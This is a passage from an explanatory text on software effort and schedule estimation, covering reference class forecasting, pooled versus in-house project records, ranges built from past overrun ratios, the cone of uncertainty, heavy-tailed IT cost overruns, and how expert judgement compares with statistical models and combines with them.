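If the records include the original estimates, an organisation can compare projects by the error in their estimates rather than by how long they took. The estimator works out the overruns of similar projects and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. A short project and a long one may then belong in the same class, provided that people estimated them in a similar way and their estimates tended to be wrong by a similar percentage.

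In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared reference class forecasting with two common alternatives on real projects. In Monte Carlo simulation, the project manager gives each task a range of possible durations, and a computer draws from those ranges thousands of times to estimate how long the whole project might take. Earned value management compares the value of completed work with the plan and projects the difference forward. Reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time.

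It is not very surprising that simulation did not perform best, because its ranges usually come from the same people who made the original plan. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, a British government document, calls simulation a "semi outside view" for this reason. Earned value is at a disadvantage at the bidding stage because no work has been completed yet.

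This result is probably based on few software projects. The comparison comes from Batselier's doctoral work, *Empirical evaluation of existing and novel approaches for project forecasting and control* (2016), which began with building a database of real projects. Its test of earned value methods used 51 of them, mostly from construction. Builders can usually count the floors and measure the site before work starts, whereas the clinic's supplier has twelve lines of text. The methods may well rank the same for software, but the errors would probably be larger.

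Batselier and Vanhoucke left open which features make two projects similar. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, put the question to 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy, who ranked project properties by how well they identify similar projects. The researchers then used the six best properties, alone and in combination, to form reference classes from 52 real projects that the managers had supplied. The gains below are the average improvement in forecasting accuracy, in percentage points:

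| Properties used | Gain for time | Gain for cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 3.2 |

Matching projects on more properties improved the forecasts, up to five properties. The gains are modest, and the conference paper does not give the errors before correction, so the share of them that the method removed is unclear. When the researchers enlarged the correction to allow for the variation in past errors, the forecasts became worse than the managers' own, by an average of 6.4 points for time and 4.1 for cost. The researchers suspect that the larger correction made the forecasts too pessimistic.

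The peak at five properties is weak evidence for using five, because the last two rows rest on only six combinations of five properties and one of all six. The classes must also have been very small. Even if each property divided the projects into only two groups, five properties would create 32 classes for 52 projects, an average of fewer than two projects per class. Projects cluster, so some classes would be larger and others empty. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) acknowledge in the journal version, *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, that using more properties makes the classes smaller and the results less reliable.

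The 52 projects came from many industries, and the conference paper does not report how many were software projects. Construction managers may also rank properties differently from software managers. The clinic's supplier could borrow the procedure by asking its own managers which properties matter before looking at the results, then testing their answers. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues also caution in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about the method's validity and limits, even though its use has spread.

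### Own records or other people's

An organisation with few past projects can use records from elsewhere. A pooled collection such as ISBSG's has far more projects but mixes many ways of working, while the organisation's own projects share its staff, clients and way of logging hours.

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether a company's own records give better estimates than records from other companies. Jeffery and colleagues compared a model built on ISBSG projects with one built on the records of an Australian company, Megatec, and found the Megatec model significantly more accurate. Other studies found no such advantage. Kitchenham, Mendes and Travassos reviewed ten comparisons in 2007. *Measuring the Heterogeneity of Cross-company Dataset*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues, reports that the reviewers could be certain of an advantage for a company's own records only when the company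 had fewer than 20 projects and the researchers tested by leaving out one project at a time.

Most small organisations have fewer than 20 projects, so this result seems to favour using their own records, but it may be partly due to how the models were tested. Leaving out one project at a time means that later projects can help estimate earlier ones, which is impossible in a real bid. It also means that a company's model is trained on almost all of its projects, which matters most when there are few. We cannot tell from the review how much of the result comes from the small data sets and how much from the test. Mendes and colleagues extended the review in 2014 and again found mixed evidence.

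Pooled collections also vary in how mixed they are. To measure this, Chen and colleagues fitted a general cost model to random samples of a collection, first using the actual effort and then using estimates from each organisation's own model. The more the general model's constants changed, the more mixed the collection. For 91 NASA projects from four centres, 14 of 17 constants changed significantly, and for 158 projects from 14 organisations, 23 of 25 did. However, drawing more samples makes ever smaller changes count as significant. The results show that the second collection is probably more mixed, but not how much accuracy an estimator would lose by using it.

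With relevance filtering, the estimator doesn't have to choose between the two sources. The estimator keeps only the outside projects most similar to the new one, using the same kind of distance as estimation by analogy. For the clinic, the estimator might keep new business systems of about the same size on a similar platform. Kocaguneli, Menzies and colleagues reported in 2010 that outside records did worse than local ones without filtering and about as well with it.

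Filtering can only use recorded differences between projects. Two firms may build nearly identical booking systems but spend very different amounts on meetings, documentation and support. Choosing ISBSG projects of the right size, for example, would not have removed the 4.5-fold difference in cost per function point between those projects and the Dutch and Belgian companies' projects.

### What to do with ten records

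An organisation with ten comparable records of its own should use them to set the general level of its estimates. Suppose it applies a rule from a pooled collection to its ten past projects and finds that they took 1.5 times the estimated hours on average. If the rule gives 5,000 hours for a new project, the organisation should estimate 7,500. If the ten ratios of actual to estimated hours have a spread of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the correction is uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 either way, which is far smaller than the 4.5-fold gap that can separate one group of companies from another.

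Ten records give only a rough idea of how effort rises with size, so the organisation should keep the pooled rule's exponent and correct only its level. If the pooled rule takes final sizes, the organisation has to apply a growth factor to early sizes first. Chen and colleagues also warn that a model tuned to one firm can become less reliable over time. The correction therefore needs updating as projects finish, and old records may no longer be representative.

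The organisation can then check whether the pooled rule is worth using by hiding each of its ten projects in turn and estimating it in three ways: from the median of the other nine, from the nearest two, and from the pooled rule with a correction based on the other nine. To reduce the effect of luck, it should choose one or two features, such as sector and early count, before seeing any results. If the three methods perform about equally, the median is the safest choice because it involves the fewest decisions. If the corrected rule is clearly better, the organisation should use it, especially for a project larger than any of the ten, because the median and the nearest neighbours can never give an estimate above the longest project on file.

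## Turning past estimating errors into a range

If the supplier kept its original estimates, it can also correct a new estimate by the amount the old ones were wrong, as in reference class forecasting.

Suppose the supplier finds the first estimates for nine finished projects and divides each project's actual duration by its estimate. The overrun ratios are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.6, so one project finished early, one on time and seven late. The developers have just estimated 10 months for a new client, a dental practice. Multiplying 10 months by each ratio gives possible durations of 9, 10, 11, 11.5, 12, 13, 15, 19 and 26 months, with a median of 12.

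This works only if the new estimate is like the old ones, and the clinic's probably isn't. The developers estimated six months for that project, which the ratios would turn into a median of about 7 months, but the supplier's nine booking systems took a median of 12. If the nine ratios come from those nine systems, and the longest projects had the largest overruns, then the original estimates were all between 8 and 11 months. An estimate of six months would be lower than any of them, and its error is likely to be larger than theirs. The supplier should find out why the estimate is so low before correcting it.

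The old estimates must also come from the same stage of a project as the new one. Suppose the developers estimated 10 months from the first list of requirements, 14 months after a month of workshops and 19 months near the end, and the project took 20. The overrun ratio is 2.0 for the first estimate, 1.4 for the second and 1.05 for the third. If the project file kept only the last estimate, the team's estimating would look almost perfect.

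Vague requirements can make early estimates look more accurate than they were. Jørgensen and Sjøberg point out in *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution* that when the specification is loose, a poor estimate can come true because it becomes the target. For example, a team with 10 months to build "online booking" can leave out the reminders and finish on time. The supplier's ratio of 1.0 might come from such a project, and a new client who insists on reminders would not get the same result.

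### Uplifts

Flyvbjerg expresses the correction as an uplift, the percentage to add to an estimate to reduce the risk of an overrun to a level the client accepts. An uplift of 20% is the same as a ratio of 1.2. To find the uplift, the estimator sorts the past overruns from smallest to largest and picks the one that the chosen share of projects did not exceed.

In the British figures from 2004, a road project needed an uplift of 15% for an even chance of staying within budget, and 45% for a 90% chance. Rail projects needed 40% and 68%. Arup calculated that the Edinburgh tram needed £400 million for an 80% chance, which was 57% above the promoters' figure. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a dam, gives an uplift of 104% for an 80% chance on hydro-electric projects.

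*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes how the original forecast's best guess moves towards the average of the past projects and its range widens to match theirs. Widening the range is often the more useful correction. The dental practice may not mind a plan of 12 months instead of 10, but it would want to know that one project in the supplier's files took 2.6 times as long as planned.

The last step is to ask whether the new project is more or less risky than the old ones, and the advice on this conflicts. Jørgensen and Sjøberg let the estimator remove the past bias if there is reason to think it will not continue, because otherwise the method assumes that the organisation has learned nothing. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that such adjustments can bring the optimism back unless objective evidence supports them.

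If the developers believe they have stopped estimating low, they can divide all nine ratios by the median, 1.2. This lowers the dental practice's median from 12 months to 10 and its worst case from 26 months to about 22. Almost every team would like to believe its estimates have improved, so a reasonable test is whether the ratios of its latest projects are centred on 1. Nine records include too few recent projects to tell, so the supplier should keep the 12-month median until it has more.

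### How many records support how much certainty

The rule that gave the clinic a one-in-ten chance of taking longer than all nine earlier systems also applies to overrun ratios. If a new project is exchangeable with n past ones, its overrun ratio has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding all of theirs, so the supplier's nine records justify 90% confidence that the new ratio won't exceed the worst so far.

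The same reasoning works for the other records. The chance of exceeding the second-highest ratio is 2/(n + 1), the third-highest 3/(n + 1), and so on. For the dental practice this gives:

| Duration promised | Chance of taking longer |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 50% |
| 13 months | 40% |
| 15 months | 30% |
| 19 months | 20% |
| 26 months | 10% |

Counting the past projects would overstate the chance of keeping these promises. Eight of the nine ratios are 1.9 or less, which would give an 89% chance of finishing within 19 months, but the correct figure is 80%. All nine are 2.6 or less, which would wrongly give a 100% chance of finishing within 26 months. With hundreds of records, the difference is negligible.

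A range with two ends uses up the records faster, because the new project can fall outside at either end:

| Past projects | Confidence in an upper limit at the highest ratio | Confidence in a range from the lowest ratio to the highest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 60% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 19 | 95% | 90% |
| 39 | 97.5% | 95% |
| 99 | 99% | 98% |

An organisation with the usual ten projects or fewer therefore can't give a 95% limit from its records alone. The rule also doesn't estimate how long the one project in ten that runs past 26 months would take.

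The 90% is also an average over all the sets of nine records that the supplier might have had. Some sets happen to contain no bad project. In about 13% of sets, the true chance that a new project will exceed the highest ratio is more than 20%. With 19 records, that happens in only about 1% of sets. If the supplier's records had happened not to include the project with the ratio of 2.6, the upper limit would have been 19 months instead of 26, but the confidence would have fallen only from 90% to 89%.

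Setting limits beyond what the records show requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. If the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve, the method used earlier for regression ranges gives upper limits of 22 months at 90%, 26 months at 95% and 37 months at 99%. These limits are less sensitive to any single record, and nine records alone could not give a 99% limit. But the 99% limit depends almost entirely on the assumed curve, because none of the nine projects had a ratio close to 3.7.

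### Tests of ranges from past errors

Jørgensen and Sjøberg tested both approaches. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of error that shows bias and spread separately.
2. Find past projects whose estimates were about as uncertain as the new one, even if they are not of the same type.
3. Lay out their errors.
4. Choose a confidence level and read off the limits.

The test used the outsourcing company's 145 projects in the Kitchenham file. Across all 145, the middle 90% of the overrun ratios ran from about 0.57 to 1.51, so an estimate of 1,000 hours would have a range of about 570 to 1,510 hours. Unlike the invented supplier, this company tended to estimate slightly too high.

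They then divided the projects into four groups, by size and by whether the estimate came from expert judgement or a more formal method, and gave each project a range based on the errors of the others in its group. Ranges read directly from the past errors did well. Those meant to contain 90% of results contained 85%, and those meant to contain 60% contained 58%. Ranges that assumed a bell curve contained 94% and 81% respectively. The 60% ranges were far too wide because most estimates were close to the result, but a few were a long way off and inflated the spread. The records had no dates, so later projects helped to set the ranges of earlier ones.

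A second test was smaller but kept the order. Thirteen software professionals estimated a series of tasks one at a time and learned the actual effort after each. For the last five tasks, Jørgensen and Sjøberg compared the 90% ranges that the professionals gave with ranges calculated from each person's own earlier errors:

| Source of the range | Share of results inside | Typical width, as a multiple of the estimate |
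|---|---|---|
| The professionals' own judgement | 68% | 1.3 |
| The professionals' past errors | 82% | 2.8 |
| A regression equation's own range | 80% | 6.0 |
| The regression equation's past errors | 80% | 1.6 |

The calculated ranges fell short of 90%, which was to be expected with only five to nine past errors. Even a range from the smallest to the largest of that many errors should contain the next result only 67% to 80% of the time. The range in the last row is narrow and no less reliable, but it depends on a single equation and five tasks, so it is only weak evidence that past errors also work for estimates from a formula.

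Asking people to recall past errors is not enough to get a realistic range from them. In *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Moløkken asked 19 teams at a Norwegian company to estimate the same web system and give a minimum and maximum that they were almost sure would contain the actual effort. Nine of the teams first wrote down how far off their company's estimates for similar projects had been. On average they recalled that 14% of projects had taken more than twice the estimated effort, which would justify a maximum of about 200% of the estimate. They gave 146%, and the other ten teams gave 150%. The exercise did raise the minimum, from 71% of the estimate to 88%. The teams apparently accepted that projects rarely take less effort than estimated, but not how far they can exceed the estimate. The supplier should therefore calculate the range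 by applying past error percentages to the estimate, rather than ask the developers for it.

### The cone of uncertainty

A supplier that has never kept its estimates might want to borrow someone else's error figures. The best-known ones belong to the cone of uncertainty, the claim that estimating error shrinks in a known way as a project passes from stage to stage. At the very start, an estimate may be four times too high or four times too low. After a first version of the requirements, the factor is two. Guidance from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory in 1990, which Jørgensen and Sjøberg reproduce, follows the later stages down:

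| Stage just completed | Multiply and divide the estimate by |
|---|---|
| Requirements definition and specification | 2.0 |
| Requirements analysis | 1.75 |
| Preliminary design | 1.40 |
| Detailed design | 1.25 |
| Implementation | 1.10 |
| System testing | 1.05 |

The dental practice's 10 months would become 2.5 to 40 months at the first idea and 5 to 20 months after a specification.

Cost engineers in the chemical industry drew pictures similar to the cone of uncertainty in the 1950s. Barry Boehm published the software version in *Software Engineering Economics* in 1981, and Steve McConnell made it famous with *Rapid Software Development* in 1996. Laurent Bossavit, who had taught the cone to other engineers, bought Boehm's book to see the data behind it, and tells the story in Leanpub's *The Cone of Uncertainty*. According to a footnote, Boehm had determined the ranges "subjectively",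 as limits that should hold 80% of the time.

Later accounts left out the footnote. Bossavit found that a 1990 paper by Luiz Laranjeira described Boehm's curve as empirically validated and did further mathematics on it. Bossavit also found that McConnell's book cited Laranjeira's paper as research suggesting that accuracy depends on how far the software's definition has been refined. *The Cone of Uncertainty*, a page from McConnell's company, Construx, describes the cone's vertical axis as the error "found in estimates created by skilled estimators".

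Todd Little's *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (2006) used estimates from Landmark Graphics, the software company where he worked, whose project managers updated their estimates regularly. He reported that the errors in estimated duration followed a log-normal distribution and that the range of uncertainty was nearly identical throughout the projects. On average, the projects took twice as long as first estimated, and the worst overran by nearly 700%.

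Shape of Code's blog post *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) replots 882 estimates from 121 of Landmark's completed projects and shows that arithmetic alone forces the upper edge of the cone to close, even if managers learn nothing as the project proceeds. Nobody estimates that a project will take less time in total than it has already taken. When a project is half finished, the estimate must therefore be at least half the actual time, so the ratio of actual to estimated time can't be above 2. At 80% complete, it can't be above 1.25.

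Suppose a project takes 20 months, and its managers always expect the remaining work to take half as long as it will. They first estimate 10 months, so the ratio of actual to estimated total duration is 2.0. At month 10 they expect to finish in month 15, a ratio of 1.33, and at month 18 they expect to finish in month 19, a ratio of 1.05. An estimate of total duration can therefore improve while the estimate of the time remaining stays equally uncertain.

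The cone is also symmetrical, but real errors often aren't. Eveleens and Verhoef compared 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects with the actual results. They found that some organisations mostly forecast too low and others mostly too high, so no single set of factors fits both. This was partly because the forecasts served different purposes. For example, a department may forecast high if it loses any budget it doesn't spend, and a manager may forecast low to get a project approved.

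McConnell replied that the cone shows the best accuracy skilled estimators can reach at each stage. Estimates for an uncontrolled project can be much less accurate, he said, and a "cloud" of uncertainty may remain until the end. Boehm's group at the University of Southern California later compared the cone with US Air Force projects and considered it confirmed.

The reply is partly right. Knowing more about a system should help in estimating it, and in the 40 defence programmes the typical error was smaller with final requirement counts than with early ones, though by much less than the cone would suggest. But a best case can't be used as a range. If estimates may be worse than the cone by an unknown amount, a supplier that multiplies and divides its estimate by two doesn't know how often the actual result will fall within that range. Nine overrun ratios from its own first estimates would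 give it a better range, and it can start collecting them with its next bid.

### How large IT overruns are

In large collections of IT projects, the typical overrun is small, but a minority of overruns are enormous. One set of 1,355 public-sector IT projects cost an average of $130 million and lasted an average of 35 months. The typical project came in on budget and took 24% longer than expected. However, 18% cost at least 25% more than planned, whereas a bell curve would have put almost all of them between 30% under and 25% over budget. Each extra year of duration added an average of 4.2 percentage points to the cost risk.

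Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, found the same pattern in 1,471 projects. The average cost overrun was 27%, but hardly any project was close to that average. One in six went over budget by an average of 200% and over schedule by almost 70%, so the other five in six must have finished about 8% under budget on average.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) has the largest collection, with 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US government agencies and half from private organisations, and 4,677 have both an estimated and an actual cost. The median overrun ratio was 1.0, the mean was 1.8 and the highest was 280. The highest was for a small customisation project with a budget of $1,500 that cost $425,000.

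The researchers concluded that the large overruns follow a power law. In a power law, each doubling of the overrun cuts the number of projects by the same proportion, so extreme cases become rarer quite slowly. For cost ratios above 2, their fitted curve is:

share of these projects with a ratio above x = (x ÷ 2)^−1.3

Of the projects that cost more than twice the estimate, 41% cost more than four times the estimate and 12% more than ten times. If overruns followed a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale, these shares would eventually fall much faster as the overrun grew. That logarithmic version, the log-normal curve, fitted the data significantly worse.

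Of the 4,677 IT projects, 495 (10.6%) are in this tail, meaning they cost more than double their estimates. The original paper gave the figure as 26.5% of the observations, which a reader could take to mean a quarter of all IT projects. The journal's *Author's clarification* (2023) explains that the 26.5% is a share of only the 1,870 projects that went over budget. Starting from 10.6%, the fitted curve puts about 4% of IT projects at more than four times the estimate and a little over 1% at more than ten times.

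The researchers suggest that such overruns happen because the parts of a system depend on one another. They simulated a system with 300 components, where half were connected to nothing, one was connected to 75 others and another to 25. A problem in one random component spread to those that depended on it. Over 5,000 runs, the total costs also fitted a power law. Dependence can therefore produce such a tail, but the simulation can't establish that it did so in the real projects, because the researchers chose the connections and allowed the first problem to multiply a component's cost by as much as 280.

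### Doubts about the power law

Mixing unlike projects can produce a heavy tail. If small projects have wildly variable overruns and large ones do not, the combined data may look like a power law even though neither group follows one. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) reports a heavy tail in raw project delays. Dividing each delay by the project's duration makes the tail much thinner, raising its exponent from 1.5 to 2.5 (a higher exponent means fewer extremes). The paper suggests that the original tail may come partly from combining different projects.

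This criticism applies less to the IT cost data, because an overrun ratio divides by the size of the estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also split their projects by size, type, duration and source, and found no significant differences between the groups' tails. But tails contain few projects, so a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

Only 29 of the 367 firms they approached agreed to share data, and the sample leaves out terminated projects, so it probably understates overruns. The data also don't show which projects were agile. *The Fractal Nature of Cost Risk* (2012), a separate analysis, also concluded that cost growth follows a power law and that normal and log-normal curves underestimate the extremes, so the general finding doesn't depend on this one sample.

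*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) compares two groups of projects, 11,011 in total, from IT and other fields. Among types of project that consist of many copies of a standard unit, 8.3% of projects went more than 50% over budget. Among the other types, 18.7% did, and the tail of their overruns was heavy enough to make ordinary statistics unreliable. A custom booking system is more like the second group, but both groups include projects other than software.

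The power law is also mainly a result about cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had schedule data for 962 projects and effort data for 158. They fitted power laws to these too, with much thinner tails for schedules:

| Overrun in | Projects | Exponent | Of those above twice the estimate, share above four times | Share above ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4,677 | 2.3 | 41% | 12% |
| Effort | 158 | 2.6 | 33% | 8% |
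| Schedule | 962 | 3.3 | 20% | 2% |

The last two columns apply each fitted curve above a ratio of 2. For effort and schedule, the researchers tested only whether a power law was compatible with the data, and with 158 projects that test is easy to pass. Little's log-normal curve for durations may fit the data just as well. A tenfold overrun is therefore much less likely for a supplier promising a delivery date than for one promising a price.

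### Why percentiles are safer than averages

An uplift based on the average past overrun is risky when overruns have a heavy tail. If the tail's exponent is between 2 and 3, the distribution has a finite average but infinite variance, so a sample's average converges slowly and jumps whenever an extreme project is added. Two analysts with different samples can therefore get very different averages. By the fitted curve, the worst overrun should also be about six times as large in a collection ten times the size.

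Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and say that the average cost overrun for IT projects does not exist. This is true only if the tail has an exponent below 2, which they found for ratios above roughly 7. Their main curve puts only about 95 of the 4,677 projects in that range. The review *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) lists IT cost overruns as a possible case. In practice the average must be finite, because budgets are limited and clients eventually stop paying, but it can still be useless for planning.

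Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend medians and quartiles instead of averages, which a single extreme project can distort. The supplier's nine ratios average 1.41, which would turn the dental practice's 10-month estimate into 14 months. If the worst project had taken 10 times its estimate instead of 2.6 times, the average would rise to 2.23 and the adjusted estimate to 22 months. The median would still give 12 months, and the 80% limit would still be 19 months.

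The 90% limit would jump from 26 months to 100, because with nine records that limit is the worst result. A percentile is stable only when several records lie beyond it. The supplier can quote the median and the 80% limit with some confidence, but it should present the 26 months as the worst result on file, not as a limit that the next bad project will stay within.

The supplier also shouldn't fill the gap with the tail from the IT data. Those estimates date from the final business case, when someone had already worked out roughly what the system would contain. The dental practice's list of needs comes from an earlier stage, so estimates made from it could easily be further off.

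## Past records and expert judgement, compared and combined

Developers at the clinic's supplier have read the tender and estimate six months, but the supplier's nine finished booking systems took a median of 12 months. The supplier has to decide which figure to believe, or whether to settle on something in between.

In most fields where researchers have compared experts with formulas, the formulas have done better. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty such studies in 1954 and found that statistical rules usually outperformed clinicians. Software estimation is an exception. *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (Jørgensen, 2004) covers 15 comparisons, of which five favoured experts, five favoured models and five showed no difference. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) extends the search to 16 studies. The average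 expert was more accurate than the average model in ten of them and less accurate in six.

Weighted by the number of estimates in each study, the average relative error was slightly lower for experts (99%) than for models (107%). After Jørgensen removed the laboratory study with the worst estimates, both figures were 78%. Of the six field studies, three favoured experts and three favoured models.

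The result depended heavily on whether the researchers had calibrated the model to the organisation. In the 2004 review, experts were more accurate in all four experiments that used an uncalibrated model, but calibrated models did at least as well as experts in the other four. A model built from the supplier's own records is calibrated by definition, so the experiments with calibrated models are more relevant here. However, three of those four used students as the experts, and the fourth gave professionals the project data in a format they were not used to.

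### What developers know that a database lacks

Experts estimate much more accurately when they have information the model lacks. In four of the studies in the 2007 review, experts and models had the same information, and the experts' average relative error was 157%. In eight others, the experts had more information than the models, and their error was 36%. The tasks in the two groups of studies may have differed in difficulty.

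Much of that extra knowledge would be hard to store in a record. Developers read the requirements in full and talk to the client. They know who will do the work, and perhaps that one of them has solved a very similar problem. A project leader may know which colleague tends to add polish that nobody asked for. The clinic's row in the supplier's files shows only twelve needs, two outside systems and the word "health".

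The accuracy of expert judgement depends heavily on the expert. In one laboratory study, five professionals with at least ten years' experience estimated ten finished projects, and their average errors ranged from 32% to 1,107%. The most accurate had the most experience of similar projects and worked by analogy, while the least accurate had a background in military software. Past accuracy can help an organisation choose an estimator, but it is a limited guide. Among twenty professionals with similar backgrounds, the correlation between earlier and later accuracy was 0.40. When two of them were compared, their earlier errors identified the more over-optimistic one 68% of the time.

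People also seem to be better at recognising similar past projects than at adjusting for the differences. In another experiment, 25 students estimated projects by first picking the two most similar past ones. Their estimates were off by 56% on average, compared with 46% for the best automatic method. A formula that took the students' choices and adjusted the effort for size was off by only 39%. The supplier could likewise have developers choose the comparable systems and use a formula to scale the hours.

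### Where expert estimates go wrong

According to the 2007 review, software projects take 30% to 40% more effort than estimated, on average. The narrow ranges professionals gave in Jørgensen and Sjøberg's test are also typical. Ranges meant to contain 90% of results usually contain only 60% to 70%. In several industrial projects, fewer than half of the activities fell between the estimators' minimum and maximum.

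Jørgensen suggests that the ranges are narrow because people start from their most likely figure and don't move far enough from it, and because they feel that a narrow range makes them look skilled. It helps with both problems if the organisation sets the minimum and maximum mechanically, for example at half and twice the estimate, and asks the estimator how likely the result is to fall between them, rather than asking for a minimum and maximum at 90% confidence. On a set of maintenance tasks, this brought stated confidence significantly closer to how often the results actually fell within the range.

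Anchoring means starting from a number and not moving far enough from it, and the number can come from anywhere. In one of Jørgensen's experiments with Sjøberg, software professionals learned what a customer expected the work to cost. The researchers told them that the customer knew nothing about realistic costs and to ignore the figure. The figure still strongly affected their estimates, and they greatly underestimated its influence. In another study, an early estimate based on little information influenced a later one, even though the estimators were told not to use it.

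Experience may not remove this bias. Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2018), in *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, found strong anchoring effects in a laboratory task that persisted after people had estimated the task repeatedly. If the clinic's manager has mentioned hoping to open online booking by the spring, telling the estimator to disregard this will probably not work. Jørgensen concludes that the only safe option may be to use an estimator who has not heard the anchor.

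Asking people to criticise their own estimates helps only a little. Jørgensen asked 13 professionals to estimate a system for swapping nurses' shifts, then to list reasons why the estimate could be wrong. They gave an average of 4.3 reasons each. Nine then raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the average rose by 10%.

### Experiments that showed people past results

If experts are too optimistic, showing them how long past projects took might correct their estimates without losing what they know. Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink (2016) tested this in *Can the outside-view approach improve planning decisions in software development projects?* Participants estimated how long software features would take to develop, then recommended which to include in a project of fixed length. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups, according to whether they saw past completion times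 and whether they took the role of developer or outside consultant.

Participants underestimated the times, put too much into the schedule and included unnecessary features. Seeing past times and the consultant's role each reduced all three problems but did not eliminate them. Nobody built the software afterwards, so the experiment shows that people planned more cautiously, but not that their estimates became more accurate. The participants also had no financial reason to be accurate.

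Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019), in *How to Improve the Accuracy of Project Schedules?*, had participants carry out a task and paid them for both accurate estimates and fast work. The task was to search each of ten grids of 16 numbers for the two that add up to 100. The instructions did not mention that the numbers had decimals, which make the search much slower. In this respect, the instructions resembled an incomplete requirements list.

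One group of 38 people estimated from the instructions alone. Two groups of 29 also learned that earlier participants had taken 18 minutes 13 seconds on average. One of these groups saw the figure before estimating, and the other saw it afterwards and could then revise. A fourth group, of 34, saw a sample grid instead, which revealed the decimals. The results, converted to minutes, were:

| What participants saw | Median estimate | Median actual time | Average miss | Average bias |
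|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 4.5 | 15.3 | 12.1 | 8.2 too low |
| Past average, before estimating | 15.0 | 13.6 | 4.6 | 1.9 too low |
| Past average, after a first estimate | 15.0 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 2.9 too low |
| Sample grid | 8.8 | 17.0 | 16.9 | 0.1 too high |

The average from past projects cut the typical error by 62% when people saw it first and by 41% when they saw it later, though the difference between the two timings could be chance. Estimates were still too low by an average of 13% in one group and 17% in the other, but these underestimates could also be chance in groups this small.

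The sample grid removed the bias on average, but only because the errors cancelled out. Individual estimates in that group still ranged from a couple of minutes to almost two hours. More detail about the work therefore helped less than a single number from past work. Participants' confidence did not indicate how accurate they were, since the median rating was 4 out of 5 in every group.

The experiment's conditions were ideal for estimating from past results, because the earlier participants had done exactly the same task. No software project has past projects that match it so exactly. The past average also left out the five people in the first group who gave up, much as a collection of finished projects leaves out cancelled ones. A few slow people raised the average above the median time of 15.3 minutes, so those who estimated somewhat below the average were right to do so.

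Professionals benefit from a model's estimate in a similar way. In a study that Jørgensen reviewed, 68 professionals each estimated one project with access to data on 47 others. Their average relative error was 243%. It fell to 126% when they also saw an estimate from an analogy tool, about the same as for the best model on its own. The professionals believed the combination had not helped them.

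### Averaging people and models

The supplier could also keep the two estimates separate and average them, instead of letting the developers adjust their figure. Four of the studies in the 2007 review tested combinations of experts and models, and the combined estimates were about as accurate as the best single method. In one study, a plain average of expert judgement, regression and analogy missed by a total of 214 hours over 26 tasks, compared with 241 for the best single method. On a second set of 26 tasks, it missed by 226 hours, compared with 223.

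The most careful test is by Ihsine and Ihsine (November 2026). They fitted three models to each of the four public files: a regression of effort on size, an average of the three most similar projects, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The Kitchenham file also has the company's own first estimate for each project, which they treated as a fourth, human source of estimates.

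They split each file at random 100 times, using 70% of the projects to fit the models and set the weights, and the other 30% to test them. Each time they compared the combinations with whichever single source had done best on the first 70%. The table gives the average size of the log error:

| Estimate | Kitchenham | Desharnais | China | Maxwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single source | 0.239 | 0.428 | 0.743 | 0.552 |
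| Equal average of all sources | 0.455 | 0.403 | 0.732 | 0.504 |
| More weight to sources with smaller past errors | 0.318 | 0.402 | 0.731 | 0.508 |
| Weights fitted to past errors, none below zero | 0.250 | 0.401 | 0.733 | 0.530 |

In the Kitchenham file, the human estimate was the most accurate single source in all 100 splits. It was typically off by a factor of about 1.27. Averaging it equally with the three models raised the typical error to a factor of 1.58. Combining them with fitted weights did little harm, because the human estimate got 90% of the weight.

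In the other three files, which have no human estimates, combining the models reduced the error by 1% to 9%. Ihsine and Ihsine used a test that allows for the 100 splits reusing the same projects, and every range for the gain included zero. Each combination also did worse than the single model in 15 to 37 of the splits. The only effect that remained significant under their strictest test was the harm from equal averaging in the Kitchenham file.

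They also tried two rules that allow negative weights, with similar results. In the Kitchenham file, these rules gave at least one model a negative weight in 94 or more of the 100 splits. The combined estimate then falls when that model's estimate rises, which a supplier would find hard to explain to a client.

Random splits let later projects help to estimate earlier ones. Only the Desharnais file has completion years, so Ihsine and Ihsine fitted everything to its 58 projects from 1983 to 1986 and tested on the 19 from 1987 and 1988. The equal average, which had gained 6% on the random splits, now did 2% worse than the single model, while the fitted weights kept a gain of about 6%. The equal average did worse because it gave a third of the weight to the regression, which had an error of 0.562 on the later projects, compared with 0.343 for analogy. With 19 projects this is only a hint, but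 this test is closer to a real bid than any other in the study.

### When an average helps

The Kitchenham result follows from some simple arithmetic. Suppose that two estimates have no overall bias, and that the weaker one's typical error is r times the better one's. Let c be the correlation between their errors. If the better one's squared error is 1, the squared error of a plain average is (1 + r² + 2cr) ÷ 4. The average therefore beats the better estimate only when:

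r < √(c² + 3) − c

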